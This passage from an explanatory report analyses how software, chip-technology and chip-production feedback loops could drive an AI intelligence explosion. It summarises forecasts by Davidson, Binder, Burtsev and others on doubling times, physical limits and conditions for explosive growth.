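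AlphaChip's connection to the feedback loop is also weak because it is a specialised system, so a more capable language model does not make it a better designer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closer to closing the loop. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, and Google included the simplified circuit in a forthcoming chip. Gemini runs on TPUs, so the system improved the hardware for future Gemini models. Google did not publish how much the change improves the chip's performance.

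Nvidia published a more precise comparison for small circuits in 2022. It said its PrefixRL system had designed an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, that was 25% smaller than one from a standard design tool and just as fast. Nvidia's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI, but these are a small part of a processor with billions of transistors.

Language models have had more trouble with the code that describes what a chip should do. Nvidia tested this in mid-2025 with CVDP, a set of 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems, and they did especially badly at reusing existing designs and checking that a design works. Models have become much better at programming since then, so that figure is probably out of date. Checking matters more for chips than for most software, because a company cannot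 fix a circuit once the factory has printed it.

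## The chip production loop: AI and robots making more chips

Chip research improves what each chip can do, while the chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI can help increase that number in two ways that people often confuse.

In the weak version of the loop, AI earns money that pays people to build factories. This is the investment loop applied to chip factories. In the strong version, AI and robots mine the materials, make the machinery, put up the buildings and run the production lines themselves.

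The opening section's test, in which AI improves but every budget stays the same, distinguishes the weak and strong versions of this loop. The number of chips does not change in the weak version because the same money hires the same people, but it rises in the strong version because better AI and robots do more work for the same money. The weak version also runs short of skilled workers, while in the strong version factories can build robots to do that work.

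### What money can do with human workers

The best evidence on the weak version comes from times when demand jumped and money was hardly a limit. Denain and Rivière (2026) collected several such cases for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War caused a surge in demand, and 2.8-fold a year once the surge began. Artillery shell production in the United States and Europe was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the cases most comparable to robots, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

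Human workers can more than double production in a year. But during the Second World War, much of the growth in production came from converting car factories to make military vehicles, and an economy has a limited number of factories to convert.

AI chip production may have grown partly in the same way. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months in recent years, which Davidson and colleagues use as a rough guide to growth in the number of chips. Some of this revenue growth presumably came from higher prices and from AI chips taking factory space once used for other chips. As AI chips fill the most advanced factories, further growth depends on building new ones.

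Building a chip factory takes time, however much money is available. A study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which *GATE* uses, found that production began 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction started, depending on the region. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but chip factories are harder to build because they also need printing machines, packaging equipment and special chemicals. The few companies that supply these have to expand too.

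AI could raise production before robots are ready. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them, and AI would plan whole factories and projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and companies about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as people who had lost office jobs took up manual work. The note suggests that together these changes could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

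Tenfold looks high because extra workers need equipment. If labour has a weight of 0.65 in production, as in GATE, doubling the workers without adding machines multiplies output by only about 1.6. The threefold figure for companies comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and some of that gap may come from better equipment. In any case, this stage ends when people work as efficiently as they can.

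### Why machines that make machines grow so fast

Suppose machines can make and run every machine that production needs, including robots. The stock of machines then grows at this rate:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Twice as many machines build twice as many new ones, so the growth rate stays constant as their number rises. In software and chip research, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so r must be at least 1 to keep the growth rate from falling. Copying a known machine does not get harder with practice, so growth in production slows only if there is a shortage of something machines cannot make.

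Davidson and Hadshar's figures can be used to illustrate how much the growth of physical capital depends on reinvestment. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, or about 48 cents for each dollar of capital. Suppose 6.5% of the capital wears out each year, as GATE assumes for ordinary capital. If manufacturers put a fifth of their output into new capital, the stock grows about 3% a year. If they reinvest all of it, the stock grows about 42% a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

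Today's economies reinvest little because extra factories would have nobody to run them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots could run the extra factories, which would make it worthwhile to reinvest far more, even without better technology.

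Without better technology, though, growth would be fast but steady. Growth can keep accelerating on its own only if machines get cheaper or better as their number grows. Any improvement is enough, because the loop is already at the threshold for acceleration. Davidson and colleagues, again setting aside human obstacles, therefore give about an 80% chance that chip production alone could sustain accelerating progress, a higher chance than they give to software or chip technology. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

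### How fast a robot economy could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

They first divide $5.4 trillion of manufacturing capital by $2.6 trillion of yearly output, which gives about two years. They then assume AI would run the factories two to four times as productively as people do, which shortens this to a year or less.

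The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, twice as well as an average person, does about six times as much as a manual worker earning $40,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot's makers can use existing factories. To double the number of robots in five months, they would have to build new factories in weeks, at great cost. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, and replacing human engineers with cheap AI might halve that. Davidson and Hadshar settle on about a year, though they write "a few years" in one line of their appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

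Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it made all its own inputs, including robots in place of workers. The tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machinery. With American production methods from 2017, output would double roughly every year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years.

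Binder's method accounts for the power stations, mines and railways that factories rely on, which also have to grow. Dividing manufacturing capital by manufacturing output leaves these out. The agreement on about one year is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the capital method to Davidson and Hadshar, and both calculations rely on data about American industry.

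The one-year doubling time also assumes an economy that has already replaced its workers and reinvests all its output. Binder estimates that such an economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half. In his simulation of the transition, growth is slower still at the start, with total production taking several years to double because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce.

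Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that as robots get cheaper. They estimate, based on how costs have fallen in other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, each one takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took one year, the number of robots would grow a thousandfold in about 4.4 years, compared with ten years at a steady pace.

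Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built. Extrapolating historical cost trends to that number of robots gives a doubling time of a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their aggressive one. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that cost trends are unreliable when extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude. They add that a single kind of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back everything else.

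### Materials, energy, land and permits

GATE's equations include an optional input that machines cannot make, such as land. Its weight is zero by default. At a weight of 0.1, doubling everything else raises output by a factor of only 1.87, so the growth rate falls about 7% with each doubling of the economy. The growth rate halves after ten doublings, when the economy is a thousand times as large. At a weight of 0.3, the highest that GATE allows, the growth rate halves after a little more than three doublings.

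Falling costs have the opposite effect. If they double the growth rate every three doublings, as in the example above, they just outweigh a land weight of 0.3. If it takes five doublings for them to double the growth rate, growth slows. A robot economy therefore accelerates only if improving technology speeds up growth more than the scarcity of fixed inputs slows it.

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials will be a lasting obstacle. They argue that no resource shortage has ever capped world economic growth, because people have used less of the scarce resource, found substitutes or improved mining. But people had decades to adapt each time the world economy doubled, and they would have much less time if it doubled every year.

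Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output. If minerals became ten times as expensive to extract, total production costs would rise by about 9%, which would slow growth only slightly. He makes an exception for oil, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

Electricity is a more immediate problem. In Binder's simulation, the supply takes about four years to double and another two to double again. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, even in the long run. If the number of chips doubled every year while the electricity supply took four years to double, data centres would have to take power from other users or run much more efficient chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that energy captured on Earth would eventually allow chip production to grow by about five more orders of magnitude.

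Permits and regulation could slow construction too. According to Denain and Rivière, companies can build a new robot factory in as little as six to nine months in China, but it takes more than two years in most Western countries. Binder expects competition to overcome much of this, because a country that allowed robots would become far richer than one that did not. In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he discusses why output might still double roughly every year under heavy regulation.

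This argument is weaker for chips than for most goods. Binder assumes that an automated economy could develop almost anywhere, but the chip industry depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A country that welcomed robots would still need those companies' machines and expertise, or have to develop its own.

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining tasks. This holds if most people can quickly learn the remaining task. But few people could maintain the machines that print circuits, so if that task resisted automation, chip production would reach its limit much sooner than the rest of the economy.

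### How the models represent the loop

GATE's planner pays more per chip the faster it expands the stock, an extra expense that economists call an adjustment cost. Relative to the cost with no such friction, the price is:

price multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

Here g is the new computing capacity bought each year as a share of the existing stock. The parameter a, two years by default, is how long the industry takes to expand comfortably. The GATE paper bases it on the time needed to build chip factories. The exponent χ (chi), 4 by default, sets how steeply the price rises with the speed of expansion.

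If the planner only replaces the 30% of chips that wear out each year, each new chip costs about 2.3 times the frictionless price. Doubling the stock every year while also replacing worn-out chips means buying about as many chips as already exist, and each new chip then costs about 10 times the frictionless price. Ordinary capital has lower adjustment costs, so expanding it at the same rate costs 1.5 times the frictionless price.

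These costs are very uncertain. Across the values that GATE allows, buying as many chips in a year as already exist costs between 2.3 and 156 times the frictionless price. The multiple depends on how fast the stock expands, not on its size, so an economy that could afford the higher price could keep doubling its chips every year until it hit some other limit.

AI does not appear in GATE's formula. If robots built factories twice as fast, *a* should fall, but GATE keeps it constant. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt raises a more extreme possibility, that AI could bypass the existing chip industry with nanotechnology if it were far more capable than people.

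GATE does reproduce one feature of the strong version. Once AI can do every task, digital workers and capital produce all the output, so doubling both doubles output and people no longer limit it. But the model leaves out robots and lets sufficiently capable digital workers do physical tasks without them. The GATE paper says that treating physical tasks separately would be speculative because good measurements of robotics are lacking.

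The Full Takeoff Model, which also has no robots, calculates the number of chips from a share of world spending and an assumed growth rate. Like GATE, it therefore represents only the weak version.

The 2026 network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues treats chips as capital that accumulates through investment, so a larger economy can add chips faster. However, the model is about automating research, not factory work.

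Davidson and Hadshar's calculations include robots, as do Binder's, but both assume AI that can already do all the work, and neither has an equation for how more chips make AI more capable. They can therefore estimate how fast factories multiply, but not how long takeoff lasts. The takeoff models link chips to capability but don't include robots.

Binder's results also suggest that once there is enough AI to run the machines, extra chips do little to speed up factory construction. They help mainly if the additional AI invents better machines. He finds that robots and chips make up only a small part of an automated economy's output, and that making them ten times more expensive would hardly affect growth. But because chips take up so little of the economy, a country could multiply its spending on them and, for a while, increase the number of chips much faster than total output.

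### Robots in 2025 and 2026

The strong version of this loop requires robots that can do physical work across the whole supply chain, so it is likely to start after the other technology loops. Manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, and production has been doubling every six months. But most buyers want them for research or marketing, because they can do little useful work. Factories bought about 570,000 robotic arms, but at the current pace, production of these arms takes eight years to double.

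Robots mainly lack skill. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for over half a century, but someone had to program every movement in advance. Binder expects AI that can do all remote office work to be able to control robots too. Recent systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using simple grippers, but these tasks are much simpler than building a chip factory.

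If robots suddenly became useful, their makers would first run short of precision gearboxes, which let small motors lift heavy limbs. Gearbox production in 2025 was enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought every gearbox. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Reaching 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. These estimates assume that people run the expansion without help from the robots.

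Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years. His forecast is high partly because he assumes that AI can already do everything people can and that investors pour money into the robot industry. It does not imply that chip production would grow as quickly. Gearbox makers work to tolerances of micrometres without clean rooms, while chipmakers work in nanometres. Robot factories may therefore multiply well before robots can build a chip factory.

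## How long each loop takes, and the order in which they start

The loops are unlikely to start together, because AI already does part of the work of AI research but robots are a long way from building a chip factory. They also run at different speeds. A company can test a new prompt in a day but needs years to open a new factory. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues use these two differences to work out which loops could drive a takeoff and how far each could go.

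### The delay in each loop

A loop's delay is the time between AI finding an improvement and that improvement making AI better at its next round of work. In the software loop, most of the delay comes from training a new model, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took about three months for the best models of early 2025. Changes that developers make after the main training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. A few software improvements take longer because they need new hardware or data from physical experiments.

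In the chip technology loop, a chipmaker needs months to bring the new technology into its factories, and many more months to make enough of the new chips to matter. Nvidia's recent growth suggests that it takes about a year to produce as many AI chips as the world already has. An AI company then has to train a model on the new chips, which adds the software delay to the total.

The chip production loop adds the years it takes to build a factory. Putting together the last parts of a factory takes far less time than making the equipment used to build lithography machines, which print the circuits.

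Davidson and colleagues think a loop can move faster than its slowest step. AI will take over the quick steps first, and the progress from those should help shorten the slow ones. They also think that slow steps often contribute little. Basic materials science, for example, matters less to chip progress than chip design does. They give examples of such steps for software and chip technology but none for chip production, where this second argument is weaker because a chip factory cannot open without its lithography machines.

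### Why software probably comes first

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. They put software first partly because the work happens on computers and AI companies can learn from their own researchers. They add that software improvements take effect soonest, so a company that wants fast AI progress has the most reason to automate this work.

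Chip research, as they define it, is also thinking and design work, but the people who do it work for other companies. Much of their specialised knowledge passes from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training an AI. The tasks are more varied than in software. Researchers also have to test many ideas in the physical world, so a computer cannot quickly score an AI's attempts. Chip production comes last because every step of the supply chain involves both physical and mental work, and robotics has improved more slowly than other parts of AI.

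These reasons support an order between whole fields, but individual tasks don't always follow it. Google's AlphaChip arranged parts of real chips years before any AI could run a software research project, because a computer can score a chip layout. Chip production could also speed up before robots are ready. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human factory workers before it runs factories by itself, since directing people requires only better thinking.

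The software loop would probably take effect first even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day. With a delay of three months for software and about a year for chips, the software loop could run four times before the first new chips arrived in quantity.

### Three kinds of explosion

Davidson and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI progress that becomes very fast because AI is improving AI. The software loop should keep running after the chip loops start, so the loops add to one another. Three combinations of loops are the most plausible.

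A software explosion needs only better software and can run on the world's existing chips. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips. AI does all the research on software and chips, while people still do the physical work. A full-stack explosion also needs more chips, so AI and robots have to build and run the factories. If the software loop is too weak, either of the other two explosions could still happen, but it would build up more gradually.

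Each added loop involves more companies and countries. A software explosion would depend on whoever owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and a single company could pull far ahead. An AI-technology explosion would also need the chip industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Davidson and colleagues add that authoritarian governments might move faster because they can make their people save more.

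A chipmaker that refuses to cooperate could delay the second and third kinds of explosion but would have little effect on the first.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate

| | Delay | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software loop | Months to train a model | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology loop | Months to adapt factories, and many months to make the chips | 65% | 6 OOMs |
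| Chip production loop | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology together | Both of their delays | 75% | 18 OOMs |
| All three together | All of the delays | 90% | 23 OOMs |

Davidson and colleagues estimated r for each loop and then judged how likely it was to be above 1. Their estimates for software are close to 1, so 50% is a natural guess. For chip technology they settled on an r of about 4 but gave only a 65% chance that it is above 1. They didn't use a formula to turn the estimate into a chance, and they presumably chose 65% because they have little trust in the rough adjustments behind the 4.

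For chip production, they used no data and relied on the previous section's argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so any improvement in the robots puts the loop above the threshold. Their main doubt is whether scarce raw materials would outweigh such improvements.

The chances for combinations are higher because the loops help each other, but the increase is limited because the loops share weaknesses. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate by itself would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83%. Davidson and colleagues estimate 75% because the loops could fail for the same reason. If extra computation did not make AI smarter, both chip loops would be weaker, and if smarter AI did not help much with research, all three would be. These shared factors also make it more likely that the loops are all strong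 or all weak.

These figures exclude the effects of regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow AI down. Davidson and his co-authors illustrate acceleration with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Population growth has slowed since then, largely because people have fewer children. A real takeoff could similarly slow because of human choices unrelated to r.

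Davidson and colleagues say progress accelerates when each jump in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, happens faster than the last. OscarD, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked them how many jumps in a row have to get faster. The first speed-up from automation shortens at least one jump even if the loop is weak, and physical limits end the acceleration even if the loop is strong. He would rather forecast when the transition starts, how long it lasts, when progress falls back to its 2025 pace, and how capable AI is by then. Those quantities are more informative about takeoff, because AI can reach a very high level quickly even if progress slows throughout.

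### How much room each loop has

The right-hand column of the table comes from back-of-the-envelope calculations in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025).

For software, the estimate starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP a human brain uses while learning over a lifetime. Judging by the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4, a model two generations after GPT-4 might take 10^29 FLOP to train. If a FLOP is as useful to the model as to the brain, software could improve by five OOMs before it learned as efficiently as a person. It could then improve further, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, their brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and evolution searches blindly. Forethought adds four to ten OOMs for this, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

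Davidson and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum summary gives 13 OOMs for software, while the body of the paper gives 12, but the range is so wide that the difference hardly matters. Davidson and Houlden use an even wider range of 6 to 16 OOMs in a later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*

The allowance for improving on the brain is the weakest part of Forethought's estimate. Evolution has had a very long time to improve how infants learn, so if much of what people know comes from their first few years, better teaching would save less than Forethought assumes. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only training efficiency. Some better algorithms also have an advantage that grows with the size of the problem, so a single number of orders of magnitude can't describe it.

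The figure for chip technology comes from Landauer's limit, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 reached about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves about 6.5 OOMs of possible improvement, but today's kind of chip has room for only about two of them.

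Energy is the limit on chip production. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add about nine more.

OscarD points out that these estimates differ greatly in quality. Physicists know almost exactly how much energy the sun gives off, but the limits on software and chip technology are largely speculation. The limit on chip production, the slowest loop, is therefore the best founded. If the number of chips doubled every year, growing 300,000-fold would take about 18 years. If software efficiency doubled every month, it would reach its estimated limit of 12 OOMs in a little over three years.

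High limits also give progress more time to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Their evidence is that developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and that a pair of fruit flies can multiply into about 200 adults in eight days.

OscarD contrasted this with a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in which AI speeds up AI research a millionfold. Kokotajlo replied that fruit flies show what speed is possible, so the top speed is at least that high and could be higher. He added that the hundredfold figure compares future progress with progress today, while his millionfold figure compares it with what people could achieve without AI at that same future date, when the remaining ideas would be very hard to find. The second ratio can therefore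 be enormous even if the first is modest.

### How a delay limits a strong loop

Most of the models in earlier sections have no delay, so a better AI starts improving the next one at once. Burtsev writes the delay into the equation as τ (tau), the time before a gain in capability returns as faster research:

speed of progress now = baseline research × ease of the remaining ideas × boost from the AI of τ years ago

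Whether the loop amplifies itself depends only on whether the reproduction number R, described in the software section, is above 1. The delay, τ years, limits how quickly the amplification can happen. A small gain can grow by a factor of at most R^(1/τ) a year, however much research the company does.

The following figures show how this limit takes effect. They come from Burtsev's equation, assuming that R is 1.5 and that ideas become 2.7 times as hard to find each year at the base speed of research.

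| Speed of research | Yearly growth of a small gain, no delay | Yearly growth, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2 times base | 2.7-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 4 times base | 7.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10 times base | 148-fold | 2.0-fold |

With no delay, ten times as much research makes growth much faster. With a six-month delay and an R of 1.5, it brings growth close to a ceiling of 2.25-fold a year, which only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise. The same R allows at most about fivefold growth a year with a three-month delay, and 1.5-fold with a one-year delay. A chip loop that takes two years would need an R of about 26 to have the same ceiling as a software loop that takes three months and has an R of 1.5.

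Using factories to build more factories doesn't depend on ideas that get harder to find, so R does not apply in the same way, but delays still slow growth. Suppose the number of machines would double every year if each new machine started work immediately. If each machine takes two years to build, the number doubles every two years. If each takes six months, it doubles about every 1.3 years.

However, a delay does not set a minimum length for takeoff. Burtsev ran four simulations with a six-month delay and loops of increasing strength, and measured the time from broadly competent AI to AI that performs substantially better. This took 72 years with no loop, about 12 years with a loop only briefly above the threshold of 1, and 0.45 years with the strongest loop, which is less than one delay. With the strongest loop, gains from earlier cycles had already made research so fast by the time AI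 was broadly competent that no further cycle was needed to reach the higher level.

Burtsev set the baseline pace using surveys that put human-level AI around 2050, and chose the other values to illustrate the mathematics. He acknowledges that nobody has measured how strongly AI feeds back into research. Using a single delay is also a simplification, since a better prompt feeds back into research within a day, while a new model takes months.

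He also shows how slow growth in the supply of compute can hold back fast software progress. Suppose that reaching the second threshold takes 100 times as much effective compute as reaching the first, and that the supply grows about 28% a year. In the simulation where software alone takes 12 years between the thresholds, an eightfold surplus at the first threshold avoids any wait, while a twofold surplus stretches the 12 years to about 16. If the supply at that date is only three quarters of what is needed, AI reaches the first threshold late as well. Chips then determine the pace, even though the software loop is as strong as before.

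### Whether AI shortens the delays

AI companies can shorten the software delay by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster instead of training a better model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this slows acceleration. Davidson's median assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios.

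That estimate assumes companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Forethought also simulated what happens if AI takes over research suddenly, when training still takes a long time and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the equations.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
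|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting under ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter when AI takes over the research, or improvements that need no retraining are large. The simulation probably overstates the effect of the delay itself, because retraining also uses half the computation, and part of the slowdown comes from doing less research.

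Both calculations assume that a company can keep splitting training across more chips to finish sooner. If it can't, the delay will shrink more slowly. Getting better data may also take time. Developers now get high-quality data from human experts or from tasks based on human work, but an AI beyond human level can't rely on these sources and must produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow software progress without stopping it.

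Chipmakers have no equivalent trade, because better chip designs do not make a factory quicker to build in the way that better algorithms make a model quicker to train. Shorter delays would have to come from new construction methods, machines that are easier to make, or designs that existing factories can print. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to turn to such designs once the quick software gains run out, and to look for faster ways to build factories. Their evidence that chip production could become very fast is how quickly fruit flies make brains, though they accept that machines might not make general-purpose chips as quickly. The software loop's delay is therefore the most likely to shrink, and it is already the shortest.

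### Gradual, bumpy and rapid takeoffs

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. The differences between them depend on the strength of the software loop and the delays in the chip loops.

In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology feedback loops together are too weak to accelerate progress. AI and robots must also expand chip production, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over time. Because the physical limits are far away, effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster.

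The bumpy scenario starts with a rapid software explosion, which slows after about three orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The chip loops have hardly started by then, so progress is slow until better and more numerous chips arrive, and then it accelerates again.

In the rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI invents much faster ways to make chips and build factories, so the chip loops start driving growth before anyone notices a slowdown.

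The rapid and bumpy scenarios differ in how far software progress goes and in whether extra intelligence can shorten physical delays. The second factor is less certain. A software explosion of six orders of magnitude could still end in a pause if building a factory took two years no matter how clever the planners were.

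## How the loops add up in one model

In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in words that AI progress was more likely to accelerate with all three technology loops than with any one alone, and cited forthcoming mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. That work appeared in 2026 as *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, written with Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek. It reduces the question to one inequality. If this holds, growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising until, in the equations, it reaches infinity at a finite date.

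Without AI, long-run growth in the model depends on the number of researchers, because ideas keep getting harder to find and only more people can make up for it. The number of people grows slowly, but AI labour can grow much faster because the economy can buy more chips and research can improve both the chips and the software.

### Two technologies that speed each other up

Davidson and colleagues start with two technologies, software and hardware. Each gets harder to improve as it advances, so neither could accelerate alone. Growth can still be explosive if progress in each helps research on the other enough.

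In a simple version of the model, the number of chips and people is fixed, and AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency. AI does half the tasks in software research and 12% of those in hardware research, so 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to software research and 0.12% to hardware research. Each 1% improvement in efficiency also makes further progress harder, which lowers the growth rate by 1% for software and 0.2% for hardware.

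A 1% gain in software therefore lowers software's own growth rate by 0.5% on balance, while a 1% gain in hardware raises it by 0.5%. A 1% gain in hardware lowers hardware's own growth rate by 0.08%, while a 1% gain in software raises it by 0.12%. If either stood still, the other's growth would slow down. But if hardware improves by 1.2% for every 1% improvement in software, software's growth rate rises by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1% and hardware's rises by 0.12 − 0.096 = 0.024%, so both accelerate.

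Growth is explosive if the product of the two helping effects exceeds the product of the two slowing effects. Here the helping product is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 and the slowing product is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. If AI did only 8% of the tasks in hardware research, the helping product would be 0.04 and the slowing product 0.06, and no mix of progress in the two technologies would keep both accelerating.

The same method works for any number of technologies. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a table of elasticities that lists how much a 1% rise in each technology raises the yearly gain in every other. For some mix of increases, each technology's yearly gain rises by the same multiple of that technology's increase. The largest such multiple is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. In the example it is about 1.03, so progress accelerates only slowly.

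### The full condition

An economy also uses AI to produce ordinary goods and services, and some of the income buys more chips. It does research on other things too, such as medicines and materials. With these included, the condition for explosive growth is:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| fY | Share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services |
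| fS | Share of tasks that AI does in software research |
| fH | Share of tasks that AI does in hardware research |
| fA | Share of tasks that AI does in research on all other technology |
| βS, βH, βA | How quickly ideas get harder to find in each of the three kinds of research |
| α | Share of income that goes to capital, so that 1 − α is labour's share |

Each β has the same role as φ in the idea production function. If there is no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), the research return r is 1/β. Davidson and colleagues use a βS of about 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1, which makes r about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for other technology. The estimates come from work by Bloom's group on falling research productivity and from a study of algorithmic progress in language models.

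The terms are easier to understand if we trace a 1% increase in AI labour through the economy, assuming AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector and labour earns 60% of income.

In goods and services, the extra AI labour first raises output by 0.06%, because labour has a weight of 0.6. The extra output then pays for more machines, which raise output again, and the total increase reaches 0.1%. This is why fY appears in the condition without the labour share. If the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on chips, it ends up with 0.1% more chips and therefore 0.1% more AI labour.

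Software research rises by 0.1%, which eventually makes software 0.1% more efficient. Hardware research also rises by 0.1%, but this makes chips 0.5% better, because r is 5. Other research rises by 0.1% and improves other technology by only about 0.03%. That raises output by about 0.05% once we count the extra machines, which are the source of the factor 1/(1 − α).

The four gains add up to about 0.75% more AI labour, so each round is about three quarters the size of the one before. If the gains came to more than 1%, the rounds would grow instead. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a general audience by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, expresses the same threshold in dollars. Growth is explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

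The condition has no separate term for chip factories. It includes them in fY with all other production, so it cannot represent robots taking over chip factories before the rest of the economy. It also leaves out delays, which, as in Burtsev's analysis, affect how fast the loops run but not whether the loops amplify themselves.

### How much automation it takes

If AI does every task in every sector, the terms come to 1 for goods and services, 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and about 0.5 for other research. The term for other research is about the same for any labour share between 0.6 and two thirds. The total is 7.5, so AI needs to do 1/7.5, or about 13%, of the tasks in each sector to reach the threshold.

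Davidson and colleagues also calculate a threshold of 17% for software and hardware research together and 20% for hardware research alone. They find that software research alone is borderline even if AI does all of it. The other rows follow from the same condition.

| Where AI does tasks | Total if AI does all tasks there | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5 | 13% |
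| Everywhere except other research | 7 | 14% |
| Everywhere except software research | 6.5 | 15% |
| Everywhere except goods and services | 6.5 | 15% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Everywhere except hardware research | 2.5 | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 | Borderline at 100% |
| Goods and services only | 1 | Borderline at 100% |
| Other research only | 0.5 | Not possible |

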